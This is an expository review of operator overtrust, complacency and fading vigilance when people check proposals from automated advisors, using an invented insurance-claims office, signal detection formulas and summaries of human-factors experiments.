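# Overtrust and complacency in routine monitoring of automated advisors, and prompts that restore appropriate reliance

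## The task, the terms and the measures

An automated advisor is a system that examines a case and proposes what to do about it. A person, the operator, accepts or rejects the proposal and is responsible for the result. Pilots and control-room staff have worked with automated advisors for decades, and AI has now brought them into offices. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes human work shifting towards a supervising role, in which a person confirms or overrules the machine's decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, observe that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight in high-risk settings, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using such systems.

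An operator who has checked a long run of sound proposals from an automated advisor tends to check the next one less carefully, and so misses the rare error. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, trace this to attention that fades during a repetitive task and trust that grows as the advice keeps proving right. These causes are easy to confuse because both lead to missed errors, but they may well need different remedies. A rest might help an operator whose attention has faded but do nothing for one who has concluded that checking is a waste of time.

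### A shift of 400 proposals

Suppose an insurer's software reads each incoming claim and proposes a payment, and one operator handles 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 72 seconds for each. Four of the 400 (1%) are wrong, or about one every two hours. If the errors fall at random, nearly a third of shifts will have none in the first hundred proposals. The operator can accept a proposal with one click, but checking it requires opening the claim file and comparing the two.

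The figures are invented, but they have the features that matter: many decisions, few errors, and a check that takes far more effort than accepting the advice.

### Trust, reliance and attention

People who say that an operator "trusts the machine too much" may mean a belief, a behaviour or a lapse of attention, and researchers measure these separately.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude rests on beliefs about what the automation can do, and those beliefs can be checked against a record of its errors. An operator who expects one wrong proposal in a thousand, when the true figure is one in a hundred, overtrusts the advisor.

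Reliance is what the operator does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as an action, whatever the person feels about the system. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator with 72 seconds per claim may doubt the software and still accept its proposal. Ibrahim and colleagues include the wish to save time and reduce workload among the pressures that affect reliance alongside trust.

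Attention means what the operator is looking at and thinking about. It can shift away from the advisor for reasons unrelated to trust, such as fatigue or a ringing telephone.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting missed errors. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to sort people by their inclination to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people with more complacent attitudes caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but say this possibility needs more study.

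Lee and See use the word "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also distinguish resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability, from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. When resolution is poor, a large change in the advisor's capability changes trust only a little. Suppose that 20 of the 400 claims are of an unusual kind and that three of the four errors fall among them. The software is then right on 85% of the unusual claims and on 99.7% of the rest. An operator who believes "it is right 99% of the time" has perfectly calibrated trust overall but badly overtrusts the software on the unusual claims, which are the ones that deserve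 the extra minute.

### Complacency and automation bias

The standard definitions come from a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They find that most accounts of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result.

The third element causes difficulty. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that it is somewhat circular to infer complacency from a missed error and then explain the missed error by complacency. Missed errors are also an unreliable sign of complacency, because careful operators sometimes miss them and careless operators will work many shifts without encountering one that matters. Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing actual checking with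 the checking that the advisor's error rate and the stakes warrant, and calling any shortfall complacency whether or not an error was missed. This definition is better, but researchers must then say how much checking would have been enough, which few workplaces have worked out.

Merritt and colleagues also distinguish complacency from trust, because workload can draw operators' attention away from a system they do not much trust. They tested ten new questionnaire items on 475 online respondents, and the items split into two groups. The items about using automation to lighten one's workload correlated moderately with the older complacency questionnaire, which dealt mostly with trust. The items about the need to monitor automation did not, and only they were significantly related to how often respondents said they would check automation in a set of imagined situations (a correlation of 0.42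 in size). Such answers are weak evidence of what people do hours into a real shift, but the split fits the view that willingness to monitor is separate from trust.

Automation bias comes from research on decision aids, where complacency comes from research on monitoring. It means using the machine's advice as a shortcut in place of looking for information and weighing it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap heavily and that attention lies at the centre of both. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake:

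- An error of omission is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so that the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.
- An error of commission is acting on advice that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up.

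In the claims office, the operator makes an error of commission every time they accept a wrong proposal. An error of omission would be failing to question a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey point out that some operators who make commission errors never look at the information that contradicts the advice, while others look at it and still accept the advice. Getting operators to open the file will help only the first group.

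### Counting acceptances and errors

In most workplaces, the easiest measure to obtain is the agreement rate, the share of proposals that the operator accepts. It is nearly useless when errors are rare. An operator who rejects only the four wrong claims agrees with the software 99% of the time, as does one who opens no files and rejects four sound claims at random to look diligent.

Counting responses to wrong and right advice separately distinguishes over-reliance from under-reliance. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice they reject. Appropriate reliance means keeping both low. The table compares four imaginary operators on the same shift.

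| Operator | Wrong claims rejected (of 4) | Right claims rejected (of 396) | Agreement | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 4 | 0 | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects four at random, all of them sound | 0 | 4 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 1% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks with some false objections | 3 | 20 | 94% | 95% | 25% | 5% |

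The share of correct decisions is almost as misleading a measure as agreement. By that measure, the operator who accepted everything scores higher than the one who caught three out of four errors.

Researchers have been slow to act on this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, chosen because each used some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis warn that how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer does not show whether their reliance was appropriate, and neither do high ratings of trust.

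They also describe a stricter pair of measures, which requires people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. These measures don't count an acceptance as good judgement when the person and the machine merely happened to agree. Twenty of the 22 studies used a two-step procedure of this kind. Routine monitoring seldom does, because an advisor would save little time if the operator had to decide each claim before seeing the proposal. Raees and Papangelis add that most studies use fixed measures and few follow how reliance develops over time, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in reliance at the end of a long shift.

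Even the right measure is coarse when errors are this rare. With four errors in a shift, measured over-reliance can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. An operator who catches 75% of errors in the long run will catch all four on about a third of shifts, and two or fewer on about a quarter. Estimating the operator's long-run rate to within about nine percentage points either way takes about 25 shifts, or 100 errors. The measure also requires knowing which proposals were wrong, and in live work nobody records the errors that the operator missed.

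### Sensitivity and criterion

Operators may over-rely on an automated advisor because they cannot tell wrong advice from right, or because they can tell but are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. Researchers also use it, as in *Beyond detection rate*, to study the vigilance decrement, in which people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they monitor.

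In signal detection terms, wrong advice is the signal. Rejecting a wrong proposal is a hit, accepting it is a miss, rejecting a right proposal is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects, so it equals one minus over-reliance. The false-alarm rate F is the share of right proposals that the operator rejects, so it equals under-reliance.

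The theory assumes that each proposal gives the operator some amount of evidence of error, which varies from case to case. Right proposals yield amounts that follow a bell curve, and wrong proposals follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards more evidence. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′. The operator objects whenever the evidence passes some cut-off, and the position of that cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the criterion, c. Both follow from the two rates:

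d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The last operator in the table, with H = 0.75 and F = 0.05, has a d′ of about 2.3 and a criterion of about 0.5, so this operator is fairly good at spotting errors and mildly reluctant to object. An operator who rejects claims at random has a d′ of zero, whatever the criterion.

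### How much evidence should justify an objection

If a missed error and a needless objection cost the same, the best criterion is the one that yields the most correct decisions. Let p be the share of wrong advice. The operator should object when the evidence is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a right one. With p at 1%, that is 99 times. The reasoning is simple: before the operator looks at a claim, the odds are 99 to 1 that the proposal is right, and the evidence has to outweigh those odds. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the same rule as a position on the evidence scale:

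c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For an operator with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 2.3, which lets through more than 90% of the errors. An operator who uses this criterion makes an average of 3.8 wrong decisions per shift, compared with 4 for someone who accepts everything unread. If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, a moderately skilled checker adds almost nothing to a 99% reliable advisor.

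Costs are rarely equal, though. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* attaches a benefit or a cost to each of the four outcomes, which moves the threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should multiply (1 − p)/p by the cost of a needless objection divided by the cost of a missed error. The next table gives the results for d′ = 2 and p = 1%.

| Cost of a missed error, relative to a needless objection | Evidence ratio needed to object | Errors caught (of 4) | Needless objections (of 396) |
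|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 99 | 1 | 3.4 | 63 |

So no single level of reliance is appropriate for a given advisor. With operators of this skill, an employer who wants 3.4 of the four errors caught must accept 63 needless objections a shift. If the same operators object less often, they will miss more errors.

The same arithmetic shows how overtrust might make operators object less often to both wrong and correct proposals, while inattention might make their objections less accurate. If the operator in the bottom row comes to believe that only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, sensitivity (d′) stays at 2, but the operator demands about ten times as much evidence before objecting. Errors caught fall from 3.4 to about 1.8, and needless objections fall from 63 to about 6. If the operator's beliefs instead stay accurate but fading attention halves d′ to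 1, errors caught fall from 3.4 to 2.8, and needless objections rise from 63 to about 122.

Real data are seldom this easy to interpret, because the theory assumes that the operator examines every proposal. Consider someone who trusts the software enough to open only half the files, catches every error in those, and wrongly objects to one sound claim per shift. Over many shifts the hit rate is 50%, and the formulas give a d′ of 2.8 and a criterion of 1.4. Those values would normally describe an operator who distinguishes errors from sound claims well but hesitates to object, whereas this operator missed errors by leaving half the files unopened. Skipping the same files out of tiredness would have produced the same figures. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to record the checking itself, by tracking where people look or logging which files they open.

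## How attention falls during repetitive monitoring

People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, even when they have no automated advisor to rely on. During the Second World War, airborne radar observers in the Royal Air Force searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why.

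### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth reproduced the observers' working conditions in a laboratory. A clock hand moved in regular steps around a plain white background, and the observer had to report the occasional double jump during a watch of up to two hours. Just over half a percent of all jumps were double, according to PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments. That is roughly half the rate of wrong claims in the imagined claims office.

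Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council book. The chapter also cites a 1974 review by Teichner, which found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it came in the first 15. An operator who spends 72 seconds on each claim gets through only twelve or thirteen claims in 15 minutes. If the same timing held in an office, most of the loss would come long before the operator seemed tired.

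That smooth curve is an average, though. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals seldom follow it and that some studies find no decline.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the decline. The observers were evidently still able to see a double jump.

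### Three ways to miss more errors

Suppose a claims operator starts a shift by catching 90% of wrong claims and objecting to 5% of sound ones, but later catches only 63% of wrong claims. The operator may have become worse at telling wrong claims from sound ones, may want more evidence before objecting, or may be accepting some claims without paying attention to them. The table shows how each change would affect the other figures, using the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion given earlier.

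| What has changed | Wrong claims caught | Needless objections (of 396) | Measured d′ | Measured criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of shift) | 90% | 20 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Operator discriminates less well | 63% | 96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Operator wants more evidence | 63% | 2 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Operator accepts 30% of claims without taking them in | 63% | 14 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Lapses of attention distort both measures, just as unopened files do. Klein and Feltmate trace the idea of lapses to Jerison and Pickett, who suggested in 1963 that observers sometimes stop attending to the display altogether. Needless objections distinguish the three cases, but most people in vigilance experiments make very few of them, which is one reason researchers have argued about the vigilance decrement for 60 years.

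### Depletion of mental resources

According to the depletion account, staying attentive is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. Sensitivity should therefore fall over time, and fall further when the task is more demanding. The account gives no particular reason for the criterion to change.

Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines in attention and lack of sleep made the decline worse. In a 1979 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Parasuraman had people listen for 45 minutes to sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, while others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing each sound with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell only among people who had to rely on memory at the faster rate.

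A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) suggested that the loss was much more widespread. It pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a fall in sensitivity in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. (The effect size was the drop between the first and last periods, divided by a measure of the random variation in scores.) The effect varied widely between tasks. It was zero in the only condition that combined a slow pace, symbols such as digits, and a judgement that needed no comparison with memory. Comparing a proposed payment with an open claim file is closer to that condition than to most of the others, so the average is a poor guide to the loss to expect in the claims office.

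The term "resources" also has no agreed definition despite decades of research, as Chong and Baldwin (2021) note in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. There is little support for the idea that the resource is energy, since the brain's total energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working on a task or resting, and local blood flow changes by 5% at most. Chong and Baldwin suggest instead that prolonged effort builds up a load on the connections between brain cells, which sleep then reduces, so tiredness could be real without any resource running out.

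### Underload and mind wandering

According to underload theories, attention falls because monitoring gives people too little to do. Operators get bored, start thinking about other things, and keep clicking out of habit. These theories predict that operators will catch fewer errors and raise fewer needless objections during such lapses, but will tell correct claims from incorrect ones as well as usual when they are paying attention.

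Hemmerich and colleagues report that people have performed worse on an undemanding task than when doing two tasks at once, and that people report being off task more often as time passes. More varied or engaging tasks have improved performance. Studies of partly automated cars show a similar pattern and are relevant here because the driver supervises a machine that is nearly always right. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis in which one such car needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. In the studies it reviews, drivers using automation typically responded more slowly to a critical event than people driving manually, and their responses slowed the longer they had been driving. Drivers also reported a larger drop in engagement when they used the automation.

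Attention may fall because of depletion in some jobs and underload in others. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. Another experiment did not reproduce this pattern.

The resource-control account is an attempt to combine the two theories. According to this account, people's mental resources stay constant and the mind wanders by default, but the control that keeps resources on the task weakens over time. In a related theory, people weigh the value of continuing against the value of doing or thinking about something else, mostly without being aware of it. Rewards for good performance improve vigilance, which would be surprising if people had simply run out of mental resources, but the improvement can be brief.

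### Rare errors and a stricter criterion

People may also miss more signals because they become less willing to report one. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory argued for this explanation in 1963 and tested it in 1965 with flashes of light that appeared every 3.5 seconds. Observers had to say whether each flash was a slightly brighter target and whether they were sure. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other flashes, showed no sign of falling during the watch. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it to vigilance. Klein and Feltmate quote his conclusion that observers' criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter, and that any statistically significant fall in sensitivity was around 20%.

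One possible reason for the change is that people often begin a task by overestimating how common the signals are, then lower their rate of responding to match the rate they encounter. Craig found strong support for this in an analysis of 30 published studies. For example, a new claims operator who expects 12 wrong proposals per shift but encounters about four might object about 12 times at first and later only about four times, though not necessarily to the proposals that are wrong.

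An operator who adjusts in this way has a more accurate estimate of the software's error rate, so they are not overtrusting it. The stricter criterion is a fault only because missed errors have such serious consequences in most jobs where someone is paid to check.

The clearest evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from visual search, in which people look through one picture at a time for a target that may not be there. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) varied only how often a target was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and some have tried to counter it with bursts of frequent targets. The claims office also has an error rate of one in a hundred,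 and a 30% miss rate there would let through an average of 1.2 of the four wrong claims per shift.

The low-prevalence effect concerns how many targets people miss overall, whereas the vigilance decrement is a change over time. Baddeley and Colquhoun examined both in 1969. Their observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest, which happened on between 2% and 36% of trials. When targets were rarer, observers caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, consistent with being more reluctant to respond. Detection and false-alarm rates also tended to fall during the session. Observers' sensitivity did not change over time, but their criterion for reporting a target became slightly stricter, especially when targets were rare.

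### Weighing the explanations

These results are hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by See and colleagues. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues proposed that many of the apparent losses of sensitivity were artefacts. If observers already raise almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion reduces hits but cannot reduce false alarms much further, so calculated sensitivity falls even though actual sensitivity has not changed.

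Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream included occasional lures, which were names of animals without four legs, and people mistook these for targets often enough to give a usable false-alarm rate. When Thomson and colleagues compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, people's criterion for reporting a target still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not fall. They found a loss of sensitivity when they also counted responses to the easy words.

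Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues went too far in implying that sensitivity hardly ever falls, and ignored much of the older literature. But Klein and Feltmate accept that very low false-alarm rates and lapses can each make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't. They also describe a newer method that varies the strength of the signal and estimates sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately. In its first use, all three changed over time. When other researchers applied it to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

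The explanation with the most consistent support is therefore that people become stricter about what they report as a signal, and support for lapses of attention has grown in recent work. People seem most likely to become less able to tell signals from other events when signals come fast and they must hold a standard in memory.

Claims work has neither feature, and it differs from laboratory monitoring in other ways that should make the decline smaller. A wrong proposal stays on the screen until the operator decides, while a double jump on Mackworth's clock lasts only an instant. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people don't get worse at detecting signals that persist. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that controlling one's own pace also helps, and a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time. They also discuss Hancock's argument that the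 vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a dull monitoring task on people who have no stake in it. Studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring count against the strong form of that argument. Still, an office worker's attention may not fall the way it did in Mackworth's experiment.

### Does a reliable machine make the mind wander?

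Overtrust might itself cause inattention. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) suggests that when automation seems dependable, operators monitor it less closely and think about unrelated things instead. It cites a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not have to operate the controls. If overtrust does cause inattention, correcting an operator's trust should also restore their attention.

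In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) then tested this by asking 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to supervise an autopilot steering an unmanned aircraft around obstacles. Each volunteer did two sessions of about 50 minutes, on separate days. In one session the autopilot chose the wrong side at 27 of 67 clusters of obstacles (40%), and in the other at 5 of 67 (7%). About every two minutes, the volunteers used a questionnaire on a second screen to report what they had been thinking about, how much they trusted the system, and how much mental effort the task required.

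As intended, participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for the less reliable one. Mind wandering unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, a moderate effect (0.55 standard deviations). But neither the amount of mind wandering (p = 0.52) nor how fast it increased (p = 0.36) differed significantly between the two autopilots. Individual trust ratings did not predict mind wandering either.

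When their minds wandered, operators rated the task as 0.43 standard deviations less demanding than when they were focused on it. Their pupils were also smaller (by 0.30 standard deviations), and they blinked slightly more often (by 0.11). Gouraud and colleagues take this as evidence that the operators had partly disconnected from what was on the screen.

With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference. It also did not test very high reliability, because even the better autopilot was wrong about once in 13 clusters, far more often than the claims software. Volunteers caught an average of 4.6 of the better autopilot's 5 errors and 23.4 of the worse one's 27, so they did not obviously check the more trusted autopilot less. Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge that complacency may take longer to develop, and that operators with thousands of hours on a system might behave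 differently from novices. The experiment does show that people's minds can wander more and more while they supervise a machine they have good reason to distrust.

### Waiting and tiring leave different traces in the eyes

Inattention may take more than one form. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish disengagement during a long wait from a decline in alertness over the session. Twelve volunteers monitored a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. The autopilot changed altitude, speed, heading or flap position, and the volunteers had to make 152 judgements about whether a change went in the same direction as the one before. The wait before each change varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and Ficarella and colleagues assumed that longer waits would produce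 more disengagement. They used time on task to study declining vigilance.

Longer waits before a change slowed people's responses, with an estimated difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. In the four seconds before a change, people who had waited longest made roughly 10% fewer eye movements between points on the display, and each gaze lasted about 3% longer. Between the first and last tenths of the session, however, each gaze became about 6% shorter, while people blinked about 60% more often and their blinks became about 20% longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop a little, but that result became uncertain once the analysis allowed for people to change differently over time.

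Gaze length changed in one direction with longer waits and in the other with time on task, which is good evidence that waiting and tiring are different processes. The evidence linking either one to missed errors is much weaker. Accuracy averaged 90% and did not change reliably with the wait or the time on task, and responses became, if anything, slightly faster as the session went on. The analysis also left out trials on which people gave no answer, about 10% of the total, and these might well include an inattentive operator's failures. No one asked the volunteers what they were thinking about, so "disengagement" here means whatever a long wait produces. Eye measurements correctly predicted whether a person's next response would be fast or slow at best 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too unreliable for a supervisor to use in deciding when an operator needs help.

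### Restoring attention without correcting belief

Reduced attention and misplaced trust often occur together. Mosier and colleagues examined aviation incidents in a NASA database and found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of those where they suspected over-reliance on automation, according to a 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues. Such incident reports can't show which fault came first, or whether correcting one would have prevented the incident.

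Correcting both fading attention and overtrust can make a large difference. In the earlier claims office example, where a missed error cost 99 times as much as a needless objection, fading attention alone cut the errors caught per shift from 3.4 to 2.8, and overtrust alone cut them to about 1.8. An operator with both faults caught about one error every seven shifts.

Fully restoring this operator's attention without changing the belief would raise the figure only to 1.8 errors per shift. These figures depend on the invented costs and on an operator who adjusts perfectly to what they believe, but they show why a successful remedy for inattention may leave half the errors in place. A ringing telephone can return an operator's attention to the screen, but it gives no information about how often the software is wrong.

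## How a run of correct advice reduces checking

Operators learn how often an automated advisor is wrong mainly by using it. Each correct proposal is slight evidence that the next will be correct too. Since checking takes time, operators have a growing reason to check less as this evidence accumulates, and even alert operators can start checking less.

### The 1993 complacency experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch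 themselves.

For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. Overall, they caught about a third of these, while people whose routine kept changing caught about four-fifths.

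Tiredness doesn't explain this gap well, because both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time. Growing trust explains it better, but not completely, because some people in the constant-reliability group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions throughout, which gave them no good reason to trust it. Perhaps people settle into a fixed pattern of checking once a machine becomes predictable, even if it is predictably bad, and a machine whose reliability keeps changing prevents this. Merritt and colleagues cite another study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

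When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, so constant reliability probably affected how they divided their attention between tasks. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention away from the automated task and towards manual work. They add that two research teams tried and failed to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen.

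The claims operator has only one task, but also has a queue. Opening one file leaves less time for the others, which may discourage checking as a second task did in the simulator. An operator with time to spare might keep checking reliable software. The comparison is also weak because even the better routine in the simulator missed about one malfunction in eight, so participants had far more chances to discover its faults than an operator whose software makes one error in a hundred proposals.

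### How trust changes after each piece of advice

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured trust after every trial, whereas most studies measure it once, at the end of the experiment. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, did a distracting task, and took a memory test of 40 trials. On each trial they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, received a suggestion from an "image recognition algorithm", and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was correct and rated their trust in the algorithm. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

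The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next. It leaves out two combinations that hardly ever occurred.

| Person's first answer | Algorithm's advice | Person's final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
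| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Among people whose own answers were right both times, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points, about three times as much as right advice raised it (1.2 points). Researchers call this a negativity bias, and it also appears in studies with far fewer failures. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. The participants' trust rose gradually, then dropped sharply after each of two pump faults.

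The imbalance need not be a bias, though, because a sensible learner would also lose more trust after an error than they gained after a success. Suppose an operator's trust, t, is the share of past advice that was right. After N pieces of advice, one more success raises t by (1 − t)/(N + 1), while one more failure lowers it by t/(N + 1). A failure therefore changes t by t/(1 − t) times as much as a success does. When t is 75%, that is three times as much, close to what Yang and colleagues found. Average trust in their three groups ranged from 57 to 82 after the last trial. When t is 99%, a failure counts 99 times as much. A trust rating isn't a probability, so the match with their result is only suggestive.

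The imbalance also does not protect operators from overtrust when errors are rare. If the changes in the table applied to the claims software, 99 increases of 1.2 points would far outweigh one decrease of 5 points, and trust would soon reach the top of the scale.

People's own results also affected how they judged the algorithm, which is harder to defend. When they had started with the right answer and the algorithm was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people partly forgave an error that did no harm. But everyone in the group with the larger drop had switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one, so they may have been reacting to being misled. Either way, an operator who catches a wrong claim before any money goes out may lose less trust in the software than the error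 warrants.

Correct advice raised trust more when people had been wrong on their own (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when people had known the answer themselves, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). People therefore seem to judge an advisor partly by comparing it with themselves. Someone who finds the work hard will trust an advisor more for the same correct advice, and may be less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

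By the end of the test, trust roughly followed the algorithm's reliability, averaging 57 in the group with 70% reliability, 74 with 80%, and 82 with 90%. But participants learned after every trial whether their final answer was right, and because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could also work out whether the algorithm was right. In the claims office, an operator gets this feedback only by opening the file.

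Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used a more flexible version of the counting rule:

trust = (a + wₛ × successes) / (a + wₛ × successes + b + w_f × failures)

Here a and b represent the good and bad experience of automation that a person brings to the task, and the weights wₛ and w_f set how much each new success or failure counts. Chung and Yang fitted the formula to data from 130 people who used an automated detector to look for threats in drone photographs. The detector was right only 62 to 70% of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it.

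Of the 130 people, 91 started with fairly high trust, and the formula's predictions were typically within about six percentage points of their ratings. Chung and Yang call them Bayesian decision makers, after the standard mathematical rule for updating beliefs. Another 25, the disbelievers, also followed the formula closely but trusted the detector very little throughout. The ratings of the remaining 14, the oscillators, swung too widely for the formula to predict well. The good fit for the first two groups is less impressive than it sounds, because Chung and Yang adjusted the formula to each person's own ratings. Still, most people's trust changed roughly as it would if they were counting successes and failures.

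### When checking stops paying

A simple version of this rule shows how an operator can learn sensibly from experience and still stop checking too soon. Suppose that checking a proposal takes one minute and always reveals any error, while missing an error does as much harm as losing 200 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the operator believes that more than one in 200 proposals (0.5%) is wrong.

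The operator starts with an estimated error rate of 1 in 100, which is also the true rate. After n correct proposals in a row, the estimate falls to 1 in (100 + n). This is the counting rule with a starting record of 99 successes and one failure, and equal weight for each new observation.

| Correct proposals in a row | Estimated error rate | Expected saving from one check | Chance of such a run |
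|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 2.0 minutes | – |
| 25 | 0.80% | 1.6 minutes | 78% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 1.3 minutes | 61% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 1.0 minute | 37% |

After 100 correct proposals, the operator expects a check to save only as much time as it takes, and so has no reason to keep checking. If each proposal has a 99% chance of being correct, more than a third of operators would reach that point by luck (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

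An operator who finds an error will keep checking for longer, because with one error in the record the estimate becomes 2 in (100 + n) and falls to 0.5% only after 300 proposals. By the end of a 400-claim shift, about 42% of operators will have stopped checking. If the rest continue in the same way indefinitely, the total will eventually reach about 45%, even though checking was worthwhile throughout.

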